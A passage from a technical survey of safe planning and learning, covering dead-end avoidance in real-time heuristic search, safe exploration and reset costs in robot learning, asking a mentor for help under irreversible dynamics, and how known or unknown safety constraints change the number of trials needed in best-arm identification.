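On 800 test problems from 18 domains, PR2 scored 17.75 out of 18 for the share of problems solved in each domain, while its predecessor scored 13.65. Muise and colleagues also switched off parts of PR2 one at a time. Switching off the part that steers the search away from actions that might be forbidden lowered the score by 2.84. Switching off the check that no step of a new plan can lead straight into a dead end lowered it by 1.57, and switching off the rule that abandons a branch as soon as it contains a dead end lowered it by 0.74, all in one domain. Switching off a part never let PR2 solve an extra problem. They did not switch off the bans themselves, so the experiment measures what PR2 gains from using the bans better, but not what the bans contribute alone.

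### Proving a way out under a time limit

PR2 had an hour for each problem, but a moving car must choose its next action in a fraction of a second, long before a planner can find a complete route. Real-time planners therefore search a small area around the agent, commit to a few actions, and search again while the agent carries them out.

LSS-LRTA* is a standard planner of this kind. It expands a fixed number of states, each time choosing the one with the lowest $f = g + h$, where $g$ is the cost of reaching the state and $h$ estimates the remaining cost to the goal. It then moves the agent towards the best state on the frontier, the outer edge of the area it has searched, and corrects its estimates. The planner can't detect a dead end that lies just beyond the frontier. For example, a car may speed up on a straight and, by the next search, be going too fast to stop before the wall.

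*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) introduced a planner called SafeRTS, which spends part of its time proving that the agent can reach a safe state, meaning one from which the goal is probably reachable. The user supplies a test that identifies some safe states and an estimate of the distance to the nearest one. For the car, a safe state is one in which it stands still, and the estimate is the number of steps it needs to brake. SafeRTS then repeats the following cycle.

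1. It expands ten states in the direction of the goal, as LSS-LRTA* would.
2. It takes the most promising state on the frontier and spends up to ten expansions looking for a safe state that the agent could reach from there.
3. If it finds one, it marks the path as safe. If it doesn't, it doubles the allowance for the next round, to 20 expansions, then 40, and so on. A success resets the allowance to ten.
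4. When the time is up, it also marks every earlier state that leads to a marked one. It moves the agent towards the most promising frontier state that has a marked state on the way, but only as far as the last marked state. If there is no such path, the agent stays where it is, if it can.

Cserna and colleagues compared the two planners in two simulated tasks. In one, a car on a racetrack could change its speed by at most one unit per step in each direction. In the other, an agent crossed a 50 × 50 grid of moving obstacles with a few bunkers for shelter. SafeRTS never failed, while LSS-LRTA* crashed more often when it had less time to plan and still failed some runs with 1,000 expansions per action.

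It is harder to say how much time the proofs add. Cserna and colleagues also measured how long each planner took to reach the goal, but plotted a planner's times only for settings in which it had solved every instance, so LSS-LRTA* rarely appears. SafeRTS reached the goal faster than the other real-time planners in the comparison. In the grid of obstacles, it did almost as well as A*, which plans the whole route before moving and whose plan would be out of date by the time it was ready.

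Two simpler safe planners show why the proofs have to be selective. One works like LSS-LRTA* but records any safe states it comes across. It crashed less often than LSS-LRTA* but wasn't reliable. The other first searches every path up to ten steps deep. This kept the agent much safer, but the car could never go faster than 9, because a car at speed 10 can't stop within nine steps. Some of its runs failed because the agent stayed safe but didn't reach the goal in time.

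No planner with limited lookahead can guarantee safety in every domain. Cserna and colleagues prove this with a forked road where one branch leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. If a planner can look $k$ states ahead and the first $k+1$ states on both branches look identical, it cannot tell which branch is safe. SafeRTS guarantees that the agent reaches the goal, but only under several assumptions, including that the goal is reachable from every state the user's test marks as safe and that the agent can wait in such a state.

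### What a proof of safety costs in Airspace

*Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, the 2019 follow-up, measured how hard these proofs are in a test problem called Airspace, where an aircraft has to cover a fixed distance. In each step, it moves forward as many cells as its altitude and can climb one unit, descend one unit or stay level. Obstacles fill 5% of the cells above altitude 1. Only altitudes 0 and 1 count as safe, so a proof is an obstacle-free path down to one of them.

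The chance of hitting something in one level step at altitude $a$ is $1 - 0.95^a$, which is 14% at altitude 3 and 62% at altitude 19. The table gives averages over 100,000 states at each altitude. The last column, calculated from the others, is the work per successful proof, including the failed proofs a planner would go through if it tried states at random.

| Altitude | Chance that a state is safe | Expansions per successful proof | Expansions per failed proof | Expansions per state proved safe, with failures |
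|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | .95 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | .86 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 11 | .64 | 21 | 4 | 23 |
| 15 | .35 | 45 | 13 | 69 |
| 19 | .06 | 68 | 7 | 178 |

From altitude 3 to altitude 19, the number of expansions per proof rises from 4 to 68, or to 178 counting failed attempts. Speed rises only sixfold, so the planner needs far more computation for each extra unit of speed. An aircraft with little time to plan does best to fly low, where it can prove with few expansions that it has a way out.

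Failed proofs take little search in Airspace because the aircraft soon runs out of moves. The dead ends in Sokoban were much deeper, at hundreds of nodes each. This probably explains why remembering known dead ends saved too little in Airspace to be statistically significant. It could save much more in a problem like Sokoban.

The larger gain came from delaying safety proofs until the search area has finished growing. SafeRTS alternates between searching for the goal and proving safety, so it often expands a state for a proof and then expands it again when the goal search reaches it. It also proves safety too early. If it proves that a state on the frontier has a way out and the search then moves past that state, a proof for a state farther along the same path would have been shorter and would have covered the earlier state as well. The follow-up paper proves that any set of proofs takes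 the same number of expansions or fewer with this delay.

The redesigned planner, RTFS, follows this rule. It uses a fixed share of its expansions to search for the goal and the rest to prove that frontier states are safe, starting with the most promising one. If that state turns out to be a dead end, RTFS deletes it and tries the next one.

With an even split between the two jobs, RTFS flew faster on average than SafeRTS in Airspace and came closer to the speed of an ideal planner that recognises every dead end without any computation. On the racetrack, the car moved faster under RTFS, but SafeRTS reached the goal sooner when planning time was short or moderate, and even beat the ideal planner. This suggests that a few lucky early choices affect the results too much for this track to be a fair test. Results in the grid of obstacles were inconclusive. Every planner avoided every dead end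 in these tests, so the comparison is only about speed.

In five Airspace problems with fewer obstacles, the aircraft flew faster when RTFS spent 10% of its expansions on the search for the goal and 90% on safety. Combined with a small change to the goal search, this split doubled the aircraft's average speed. The aircraft can only use a high, fast route if the planner has shown that it can get down again, so safety proofs limited its speed in this problem.

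### Exploring without getting stuck

Unlike these planners, a learner doesn't know the rules of its world and has to discover them by trying actions. Most learning algorithms with guarantees about exploration assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. This assumption fails for a robot that can drive into a crater and not get out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the assumption with a constraint that the agent may use only policies guaranteed to leave it a way back. Among these, the agent picks the one that explores most. The method may miss the best way to explore because it considers only a subset of the safe policies, but it still explored better than classical methods in experiments that included simulated Martian terrain.

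*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested the return condition separately from the condition that each step be safe. A simulated rover had to map an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater and a hill. A version that checked only whether each step was safe soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target and stopped exploring. Another version checked only the way back, and concluded that it could reach every state, including the unsafe ones. The full method checked both and explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, while a simpler safe method covered only a small part in the same number of iterations. The stricter constraint made the search more efficient here because it kept the rover from getting stuck and losing the rest of its run.

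### The cost of a reset

When a robot in a laboratory gets stuck, somebody can usually free it, but this reset takes time that a count of attempts leaves out. Suppose an attempt takes a robot arm 10 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to put the objects back. With a reset after every attempt, each attempt takes 40 seconds. With one reset for every 20 attempts, the average is 11.5 seconds, so the robot could need three times as many attempts and still finish sooner. The formula for when a safety check is worthwhile includes a term for reset time.

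*Back to Reality for Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that researchers should count reset time when they compare learning methods that need different numbers of resets. By the same reasoning, a safety constraint that makes an agent learn less per attempt can still help it learn more per hour if it prevents enough resets.

Researchers have tried to avoid resets by training a second policy to undo what the first one did. In one task in *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), each of the robot's attempts lasted 20 steps, but it received an outside reset only every 400 steps. The method could in theory run with no manual resets, but it needed a few to recover from certain states.

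Fewer resets also make learning harder. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a robot with resets earned high reward in training whether it worked from camera images or exact positions. Without resets, it earned high reward only when working from exact positions, and even then it performed very poorly when tested afterwards. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, also found that the robot learned less from each step of interaction when the scene was reset less often. Returning only the arm to its starting position helped, and the robot can do that by itself.

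Another way to save resets is to stop an attempt before it goes wrong. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a policy that brings the agent back to its starting state, and ends an attempt early if the agent is about to enter a state it could not return from. Some tasks then needed only a few manual resets. The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or one like it, and needed a reset. The method also treats all resets as equally bad, although some are much worse than others. The experiments were in simulation, where a reset takes almost no time, so they show how many resets the method saves but not how much time.

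Measurements on real robots are only beginning. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) proposes choosing what a robot practises by how much its skill improves, minus a penalty for time, joint wear and human help. So far it has results only for two rules that leave out this penalty. Automatic resets can also hide work that people did beforehand. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024), a robot learned to hang an oven mitt on a hook, and after a failed attempt it pulled the mitt back by a string that someone had thought to tie between them.

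Human help can also come during an attempt. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested a system that manages human interventions while a robot arm learns, on five real tasks. Compared with HiL-SERL, an earlier method in which a person corrects the robot, it cut interventions by 57% and raised average success by 8.6%. Asking for less help did not slow learning in these tests. Each intervention took up training steps, so plausibly many of those under HiL-SERL had taught the robot little.

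### When to ask for help

Some mistakes cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one and risking low reward forever. No learning algorithm can do well here without some outside information.

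A mentor can provide this information. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that meets a new situation $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps. It either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows it the right action, or at least the one the mentor would take. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the probability that the action avoids a catastrophe at that step, and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's regret is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

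$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor's action was right in situation $x'$, then taking it in $x$ increases the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

Even so, they prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its steps has a regret that approaches 1 as $T$ grows. The mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe, but the agent almost surely causes one. To stay safe, the agent would have to ask about a share of its steps that does not shrink.

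The proof divides the range of situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. That makes about 450,000 wrong actions, and the chance that none of them ends in disaster is about 1 in 77,000.

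The situation changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent can learn. The agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must not be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension grows without limit as the run gets longer. If it is finite, and the situations don't cluster too heavily in a few places, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor fall to zero as $T$ grows. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the same result holds for any sequence of situations.

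The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. From time to time it asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of the policies that got the answer wrong. The rest of the time, it picks a policy according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has ever recommended that policy's action in a similar situation. It takes the action if so and asks the mentor otherwise. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check keeps each mistake small, because the agent only acts alone where a wrong action can't be much worse than the right one.

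That agent only has to avoid catastrophe, which it could do without doing anything useful. The 2025 paper adds rewards, in a world with unlimited states, irreversible actions and no resets. It proves that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without modification. The proof works by treating the chance of ending up in a worse state than the mentor would as a kind of catastrophe. Both the total reward lost and the number of questions grow more slowly than $T$, so their averages per step approach zero as $T$ grows.

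They may fall slowly, though. If $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation, the bound on questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 paper and as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 one. The table gives each bound as a share of the steps in a million-step run, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

| Features | Share of steps with a question, 2024 bound | Share of steps with a question, 2025 bound |
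|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

These are worst-case upper limits, and a real agent may need far fewer questions. But a robot's situation usually takes many more than ten features to describe, and the theory alone does not guarantee that such a robot will gain much independence within a million steps. Both guarantees are also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can meet them and still cause a catastrophe.

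## When a known constraint makes the best option easier or harder to identify

In many searches, an agent can always try again. An automated laboratory comparing recipes for a material, for example, can keep making samples and measuring their strength. It needs many trials because the measurements vary from sample to sample. If a safety rule bans one recipe because it uses a toxic solvent, the ban can greatly increase or decrease the number of trials needed.

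Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the "arms" of a row of slot machines. The learner has $K$ options, and each trial of option $a$ gives a reward equal to an unknown average $\mu_a$ plus noise. The learner tries one option at a time, decides when to stop, and names the option it believes is best. It must be right with probability at least $1-\delta$ while using as few trials as possible on average.

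### The fewest trials any learner needs

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved a lower bound that holds for every learner that meets this standard. If $\tau$ is the number of trials before the learner stops, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge T \cdot \mathrm{kl}(\delta \,\|\, 1-\delta), \qquad \mathrm{kl}(\delta \,\|\, 1-\delta) = \delta \log\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} + (1-\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

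The second factor depends only on the confidence required. It is about 1.76 for $\delta = 0.1$ and 4.50 for $\delta = 0.01$. The first factor, $T$, is the characteristic time, which measures how hard the particular problem is. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1,

$$\frac{1}{T} = \max_{w} \min_{\lambda} \sum_{a} w_a \frac{(\mu_a - \lambda_a)^2}{2},$$

where $w_a$ is the share of trials that go to option $a$. Each $\lambda$ is an alternative set of averages under which a different answer would be right.

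The proof compares the true world, where the options have averages $\mu$, with an alternative world $\lambda$, where the true world's correct answer is wrong. For $\delta = 0.1$, the learner must give that answer at least 90% of the time in the true world and at most 10% of the time in the alternative. To do this, it needs $\mathrm{kl}(\delta \,\|\, 1-\delta)$ of evidence to tell the two worlds apart. A trial of option $a$ supplies $(\mu_a - \lambda_a)^2/2$ of evidence on average. The formula takes the minimum over $\lambda$ because the learner has to rule out every alternative, including the most confusing one. The maximum over $w$ assumes that the learner divides its trials in the best possible way.

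With two options whose averages are 1.0 and 0.95, it is best to split the trials equally. The most confusing alternative is a world in which both options average 0.975, with the second slightly ahead. Each trial supplies $0.025^2/2 = 0.0003125$ of evidence, so the characteristic time $T$ is 3,200. In general, $T = 8/\Delta^2$ for two options with a gap of $\Delta$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of trials, while going from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies it by only about 2.6.

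For more than two options, $T$ usually has no simple formula. But *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) shows that $T$ always lies between $8/\Delta^2$ and $4K/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two options.

### Two bans with opposite effects

Carlsson and colleagues extended the lower bound to problems with a known constraint and proved that the constraint can make the best option easier or harder to identify. The simplest constraint is an outright ban. The table shows the bound for two sets of three recipes, with unit noise and $\delta = 0.1$.

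| Average rewards | Ban | Gap between the best two allowed | Characteristic time | Fewest trials, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.95, 0.4 | none | 0.05 | 3,206 | 5,635 |
| 1.0, 0.95, 0.4 | the 0.4 option | 0.05 | 3,200 | 5,625 |
| 1.0, 0.95, 0.4 | the 0.95 option | 0.6 | 22 | 39 |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.45 | none | 0.5 | 43 | 75 |
| 1.0, 0.5, 0.45 | the 1.0 option | 0.05 | 3,200 | 5,625 |

In the first set, the learner needs nearly all its trials to separate the two best recipes. Banning the runner-up removes that comparison and cuts the minimum number of trials from over 5,600 to 39. In the second set, the best recipe is far ahead and easy to spot. Once it is banned, the learner has to separate two almost equally good recipes, which takes about 75 times as many trials. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) uses the term "deceivers" for options,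 such as the 1.0 recipe, that break the rule but score higher than the best allowed option.

Banning the 0.4 recipe saves almost no trials, because a sensible learner gives such a poor option less than 0.2% of them anyway. In the blind search over action sequences, every banned action shrank the search by a similar amount. Here, which options a rule removes matters much more than how many.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest which effect is more typical. In their model, the options' average rewards come from normal distributions, and the learner may decline to answer with a small probability $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small but much larger than $\delta$, the expected number of trials approaches $8\kappa^2 \log(\alpha/\delta)/\alpha$, where $\kappa$ measures how common near-ties between the best two options are. If all the averages come from the same distribution, $\kappa$ is 1.5 times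 as large for three options as for two. A rule that bans one of three options without regard to reward would therefore cut the expected number of trials by a factor of $1.5^2 = 2.25$. But if the rule always bans the best of the three, near-ties between the remaining two are as common as near-ties at the top were before, so there is no reason to expect fewer trials. A constraint therefore probably helps on average if an option's safety is unrelated to its reward, but is less likely to help if the unsafe options tend to be the most rewarding, like the ledge in the maze.

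### Rules that limit a mixture

Carlsson and colleagues also cover rules that limit how often the final policy may use an option. A policy $\pi$ gives the proportion of the time each option is used, and the rules are linear inequalities, $B\pi \le c$, that the learner knows in advance. The best allowed policy, $\pi^*$, may have to mix several options. In one of their examples, the tastiest meal plan that meets certain nutritional limits may have to combine several dishes.

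The learner doesn't have to compare $\pi^*$ with every other policy. The allowed policies form a solid with flat sides, and the best one sits at a corner. It is enough to rule out the neighbouring corners, which are the policies reached by giving up one of the limits that currently bind and moving along an edge until another limit binds. For unit noise, the characteristic time becomes

$$\frac{1}{T} = \max_{w} \min_{\pi'} \frac{\big(\sum_a \mu_a (\pi^*_a - \pi'_a)\big)^2}{2 \sum_a (\pi^*_a - \pi'_a)^2 / w_a},$$

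where $\pi'$ runs over the neighbouring corners. The top of the fraction is the square of the reward lost by choosing the rival $\pi'$. The bottom grows with the difference between the two policies' proportions. A rival is therefore hard to rule out if it uses the options very differently from $\pi^*$ but earns almost the same.

Dividing the reward lost by the length of the vector $\pi^* - \pi'$ gives $d$, the distance from the true averages to the nearest set of averages at which the rival would be just as good. If $d$ is the distance for the nearest rival, $T$ lies between $2/d^2$ and $2K/d^2$ when the rule doesn't restrict the trials. A constraint makes the search easier if it removes the nearest rivals and harder if it creates nearer ones.

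In the maze, always taking the ledge would earn 15 points more than always taking the long route. The best policy under the budget of 0.02 falls per run earned only 6 points more, because it differs from always taking the long route in only 40% of runs. This factor of 0.4 cancels out in the formula, so the smaller gap does not in itself make the comparison harder. If the scores on both routes were equally noisy, the budget would not change the number of trials needed, because the robot would still only have to find out which route scores higher.

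With more options, the same rule can make the best one easier or harder to identify. One of Carlsson and colleagues' experiments has five options. Options 1 and 2 together can make up at most half of the policy, and options 3 and 4 together can also make up at most half.

Suppose the averages are 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Without the rule, option 1 is ahead of the others by at least 0.5, and $T$ is at most 80. With the rule, the best policy divides its choices equally between options 1 and 5. The learner must then establish that option 5 is better than options 3 and 4, a gap of only 0.1, and $T$ is at least 800.

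If the averages are 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.8, the rule helps. Without it, the learner must find out whether option 1 or option 4 is better, so $T$ is at least 3,200. With it, the best policy uses each of them half the time, so the learner doesn't need to know which is better. The closest remaining comparison is between 0.95 and 0.8, and $T$ is between 356 and 889. A rule that forces a mixture can therefore reduce the number of trials needed without banning any option.

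Carlsson and colleagues give a second lower bound on the characteristic time, based on how sensitive the best policy is to small changes in the limits. It is too loose to show whether a given rule helps. For the recipes with averages 1.0, 0.95 and 0.4, the bound is at most 5.5, while the true characteristic time is 3,206.

### Rules that also bind the trials

So far the rule has been an end-of-time constraint. An anytime constraint also limits the shares $w$, but this never lowers the minimum number of trials. $1/T$ is a maximum over the permitted shares, and restricting the shares cannot increase that maximum, so $T$ cannot fall.

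An outright ban requires no extra trials in its anytime form, where it applies to every trial as well as the final choice. Trials of a banned recipe reveal nothing about the others, so an efficient learner would skip them even if they were allowed. An anytime rule does require extra trials when it limits how often the learner can try options worth testing.

Carlsson and colleagues tested a problem with eight options, whose average rewards are 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0, −0.5, −1, −2 and −3. The rule is $7\pi_1 + 7\pi_2 + \pi_3 \le 0.5$, where $\pi_i$ is the share of choices given to option $i$, so a policy can use the two best options in at most about 7% of cases combined. The best allowed policy splits its choices evenly between options 3 and 4. If the rule applies only to the final policy, the most efficient learner gives 43% of its trials to option 3 and 9% to option 1, which would put the left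 side of the inequality at about 1.2. If the rule also applies during learning (the anytime version), these shares fall to 32% and 2%. The characteristic times for the two allocations are roughly 370 and 450, so the anytime version needs about a fifth more trials.

Restrictions on the trials can lengthen the search far more than that. Russo and Vannella (2024) studied rules that reserve a minimum share of the trials for each option in *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. Their aim was fair sampling, but a safety rule that limits how often the learner may try a promising option has the same effect. Suppose there are ten options, and nine are equally far behind the best. Without a rule, the most efficient learner gives the best option a quarter of its trials. If each of the other nine must receive at least 10% of the trials, Russo and Vannella's formula gives a characteristic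 time 25% longer. If each must receive at least 11%, only 1% of the trials are left for the best option, and the characteristic time is 6.8 times as long as without a rule.

### Adding the rule after the strategy is chosen

Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, reaches the lower bound in the limit of very high confidence. After each trial it updates its estimates of the averages, works out which shares $w$ would be best if they were correct, and tries the option that is furthest behind its share. It also keeps trying every option, since an unlucky first result might otherwise lead it to abandon the best one. It stops when the evidence rules out every alternative under which its current answer would be wrong.

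Carlsson and colleagues adapted it by using the constrained formula to calculate the shares and decide when to stop. They also wrote a faster version that treats the formula as a game in which one player chooses the shares and the other chooses the most confusing alternative. Both versions reach the constrained lower bound in the limit of high confidence, and they came close to it in most experiments at $\delta = 0.1$.

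For comparison, Carlsson and colleagues also tested the unconstrained strategy with the rule added afterwards. The learner works out its shares as if there were no rule. If the rule forbids those shares, the learner moves them to the nearest permitted ones, a step called projection. In the eight-option problem with 1,000 runs, this was the slowest of the methods. When the rule applied only to the answer, it was even slower than uniform sampling, which tries every option equally often.

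The shares to which each method converges explain the result. The last column of the table is approximate because it comes from putting those shares into the constrained formula.

| When the rule binds | Method | Trials on options 1 and 2 | Trials on options 3 and 4 | Characteristic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the answer | best shares | 11% | 79% | 370 |
| Only on the answer | uniform sampling | 25% | 25% | 1,140 |
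| Only on the answer | unconstrained strategy | 85% | 8% | 3,600 |
| On the trials too | best shares | 3% | 86% | 450 |
| On the trials too | unconstrained strategy, projected | 5% | 30% | 1,060 |

Without a rule, the hard part of this problem is telling option 1 from option 2, and the unconstrained strategy uses 85% of its trials to do so. With the rule, that distinction hardly matters, because neither option can make up more than a small part of the answer. The learner instead needs to know how options 3 and 4 compare with the alternatives, but the unconstrained strategy rarely tests either one.

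When the rule also applies to the trials, the projection takes most of the trials away from options 1 and 2. But it spreads them by distance, regardless of how informative they would be, so 64% of the trials go to options 5 to 8, which are all clearly worse than option 4. A safety rule can therefore make a search much slower than necessary if the search strategy is designed without it, even when every trial and the final answer obey the rule. In this problem, when only the answer is constrained, an agent that knows the rule from the start needs roughly a tenth as many trials as one that doesn't. When the trials are constrained too, it needs less than half as many.

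Better strategies also helped less under anytime rules in other experiments. In one, the learner had to recommend a mixture of twelve films with at most 30% action, at least 30% drama and at least 30% family films. The films were real but the viewers' ratings were simulated. Both algorithms from Carlsson and colleagues needed fewer trials than uniform sampling, whose results also varied a lot from run to run. The methods differed more when the limits applied only to the final recommendation. Carlsson and colleagues point out that tight limits on the trials leave an adaptive learner little room to adapt.

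Taking the rule into account requires more computation per trial. With normally distributed rewards, the adapted Track-and-Stop took 0.03 seconds to choose each trial and the game version took 0.005, compared with 0.001 for uniform sampling. With yes-or-no rewards, for which the algorithm must solve part of the problem numerically, Track-and-Stop took one second and the game version took 0.02. These delays don't matter in a laboratory where each sample takes an hour, but they might for an agent that runs thousands of fast simulations.

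### Accepting a near-best answer

Finding the best option takes the most trials when another is nearly as good, which is also when a mistake matters least. After the ban on the 1.0 recipe, the learner needs at least 5,625 trials to avoid choosing a recipe that is only 0.05 worse. If it may instead recommend anything within 0.05 of the best, it only has to rule out the possibility that the 0.45 recipe is better by more than 0.05. This doubles the relevant gap to 0.1 and lowers the minimum to about 1,400 trials. Carlsson and colleagues note that their algorithms would need some changes to work with such a tolerance, because several answers can then be correct and the learner might keep switching between them.

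Allowing a tolerance on the reward does not remove the dependence on the exact limit. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2026) gives a three-option example in which changing the constraint that binds at the best policy by 0.005 makes a different policy best and raises the number of trials needed to the order of 40,000. Das and Basu therefore look for a near-best policy when the learner has to estimate the constraint from noisy measurements. Not knowing which options are allowed can occasionally add less difficulty than expected, because the learner can discard an option either for breaking the constraint or for performing badly, whichever is easier to establish (*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, 2025).

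## Learning an unknown safety limit while staying inside it

Unlike the learners in the previous section, a doctor testing a new drug usually doesn't know the safety limit before she starts. She knows a low dose that is safe, but not the dose at which the side effects become dangerous, and she can't find out by exceeding it. She has to learn at the same time which treatments work and which are allowed, and she can only give patients doses she has already shown to be safe.

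### A drug trial with an unknown dose limit

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, turn this into a search problem. For each patient, the learner picks a drug $i$ and a dose $a$, then observes an effect of $a\theta_i$ and side effects of $a\mu_i$, both with random noise. Here $\theta_i$ and $\mu_i$ are the drug's effect and side effects per unit of dose. A dose is safe if $a\mu_i \le \gamma$. The learner knows the limit $\gamma$ and one safe starting dose for each drug, but not $\theta_i$ or $\mu_i$. It has to identify the drug with the greatest effect at that drug's highest safe dose.

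The highest safe dose of drug $i$ is $\gamma/\mu_i$, so its greatest safe effect is $\gamma\theta_i/\mu_i$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which this falls short of the best drug's greatest safe effect, and mark the best drug's own values with a star. If both kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 1, the number of patients $\tau$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge \frac{2}{3}\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\sum_{i \ne *} \frac{1 + \theta_*^2/\mu_*^2 + \theta_i^2/\mu_i^2}{\Delta_i^2},$$

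where $\delta$ is again the accepted chance of a wrong answer. The sum runs over every drug except the best one.

Without the two ratios, this would be the usual bound for finding the best option, where the number of trials grows as $1/\Delta_i^2$. The ratios measure the extra work of finding the limit. With $\gamma = 1$ and two drugs whose ratios $\theta/\mu$ are 1.0 and 0.95, the numerator is 2.9, so not knowing the limit roughly triples the bound. If the ratios are 3.0 and 2.95, the gap between the drugs is still 0.05, but the numerator is 18.7.

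The ratio converts errors about side effects into errors about benefit. If a drug's ratio is 3, each extra unit of tolerated side effects allows three more units of effect, so an error of 0.1 in the measured side effects becomes an error of 0.3 in the drug's greatest safe effect. Because errors enter the bound squared, the ratio gives the term $3^2 = 9$, and a blood test that halved the noise in the side-effect measurements would cut the two added terms to a quarter.

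These terms arise because the right answer depends on where the safety limit lies, not because the learner must be cautious. Even a learner that may give any safe dose from the first patient on needs the extra patients, as long as it isn't told that the permitted doses end at the safety limit.

Wang and colleagues' own algorithm also has to be cautious, so in each round it gives each remaining drug at the highest dose it has proved safe so far. It then updates its estimates of $\theta_i$ and $\mu_i$, raises the doses, and drops any drug that can no longer be the best. Each round halves the permitted error, which takes about four times as many patients. Higher doses make the effect easier to distinguish from noise. At a tenth of the dose, the algorithm would need a hundred times as many patients to measure $\theta_i$ equally well.

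If the doses have no other upper limit, this algorithm matches the lower bound up to constants, logarithms and some terms that depend on the starting doses and on $\gamma$, but not on the gaps between the drugs. Proving each dose safe before using it therefore adds little when two drugs are nearly equal, because the search is already long, but the extra terms could dominate when the best drug is far ahead. One of them grows as $1/\gamma^8$, so halving the limit multiplies it by 256, although this probably reflects the method of proof more than the real difficulty.

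The match also depends on effects and side effects increasing linearly with the dose. For curved responses, Wang and colleagues let the learner exceed the limit by a small margin, because they could not otherwise guarantee that it would find the best drug.

### Forced exploration with weak tests

A safety limit can also lengthen the search when the best option is safe. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) tests this with four options whose rewards depend on three shared features. The best option earns 2 and the runner-up earns 1.99. They differ mainly in the second feature, so the most informative test is a third option that isolates this feature and earns nothing.

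That third option is unsafe above half strength. The learner starts with only the information that a fifth of full strength is safe for every option, so it first tries all four options equally often at that strength. This forced exploration lasted 800 rounds in the experiment. The learner then works out how strongly it can safely use each option and runs an ordinary search within those limits.

| Algorithm | Rounds before stopping | Share of unsafe trials |
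|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1,915 | 93.5% |
| Safe search | 4,254 | 0% |

The safe search took 2.2 times as long, averaged over ten runs. The paper lists the same 800 rounds of forced exploration for both algorithms, so much of the difference probably comes from the second phase. A trial at half strength gives a quarter of the information of a full one, and a trial at a fifth gives one twenty-fifth. Both leading options were safe at full strength, so the constraint did not change the answer. It lengthened the search only by weakening the test that separated those options.

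In theory, the forced exploration must also last about four times as long if the error permitted in the final answer is halved. Shang and colleagues found that the learner can save time by updating its safe strengths throughout the search, instead of fixing them after the first phase.

### Regret when every trial counts

A company that tests new designs on its own website cares about the revenue it loses during the search. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) lets such a company explore as long as its total revenue never falls below a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what the current design would have earned.

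Suppose the current design earns 0.5 per visitor and the company tolerates a loss of 10%, so $\alpha = 0.1$. Each visitor who sees the current design adds 0.05 to the budget for experiments, and each visitor who sees a design that earns nothing uses up 0.45. It therefore takes nine visitors to the current design to offset one such trial, or 99 if the company tolerates only a 1% loss.

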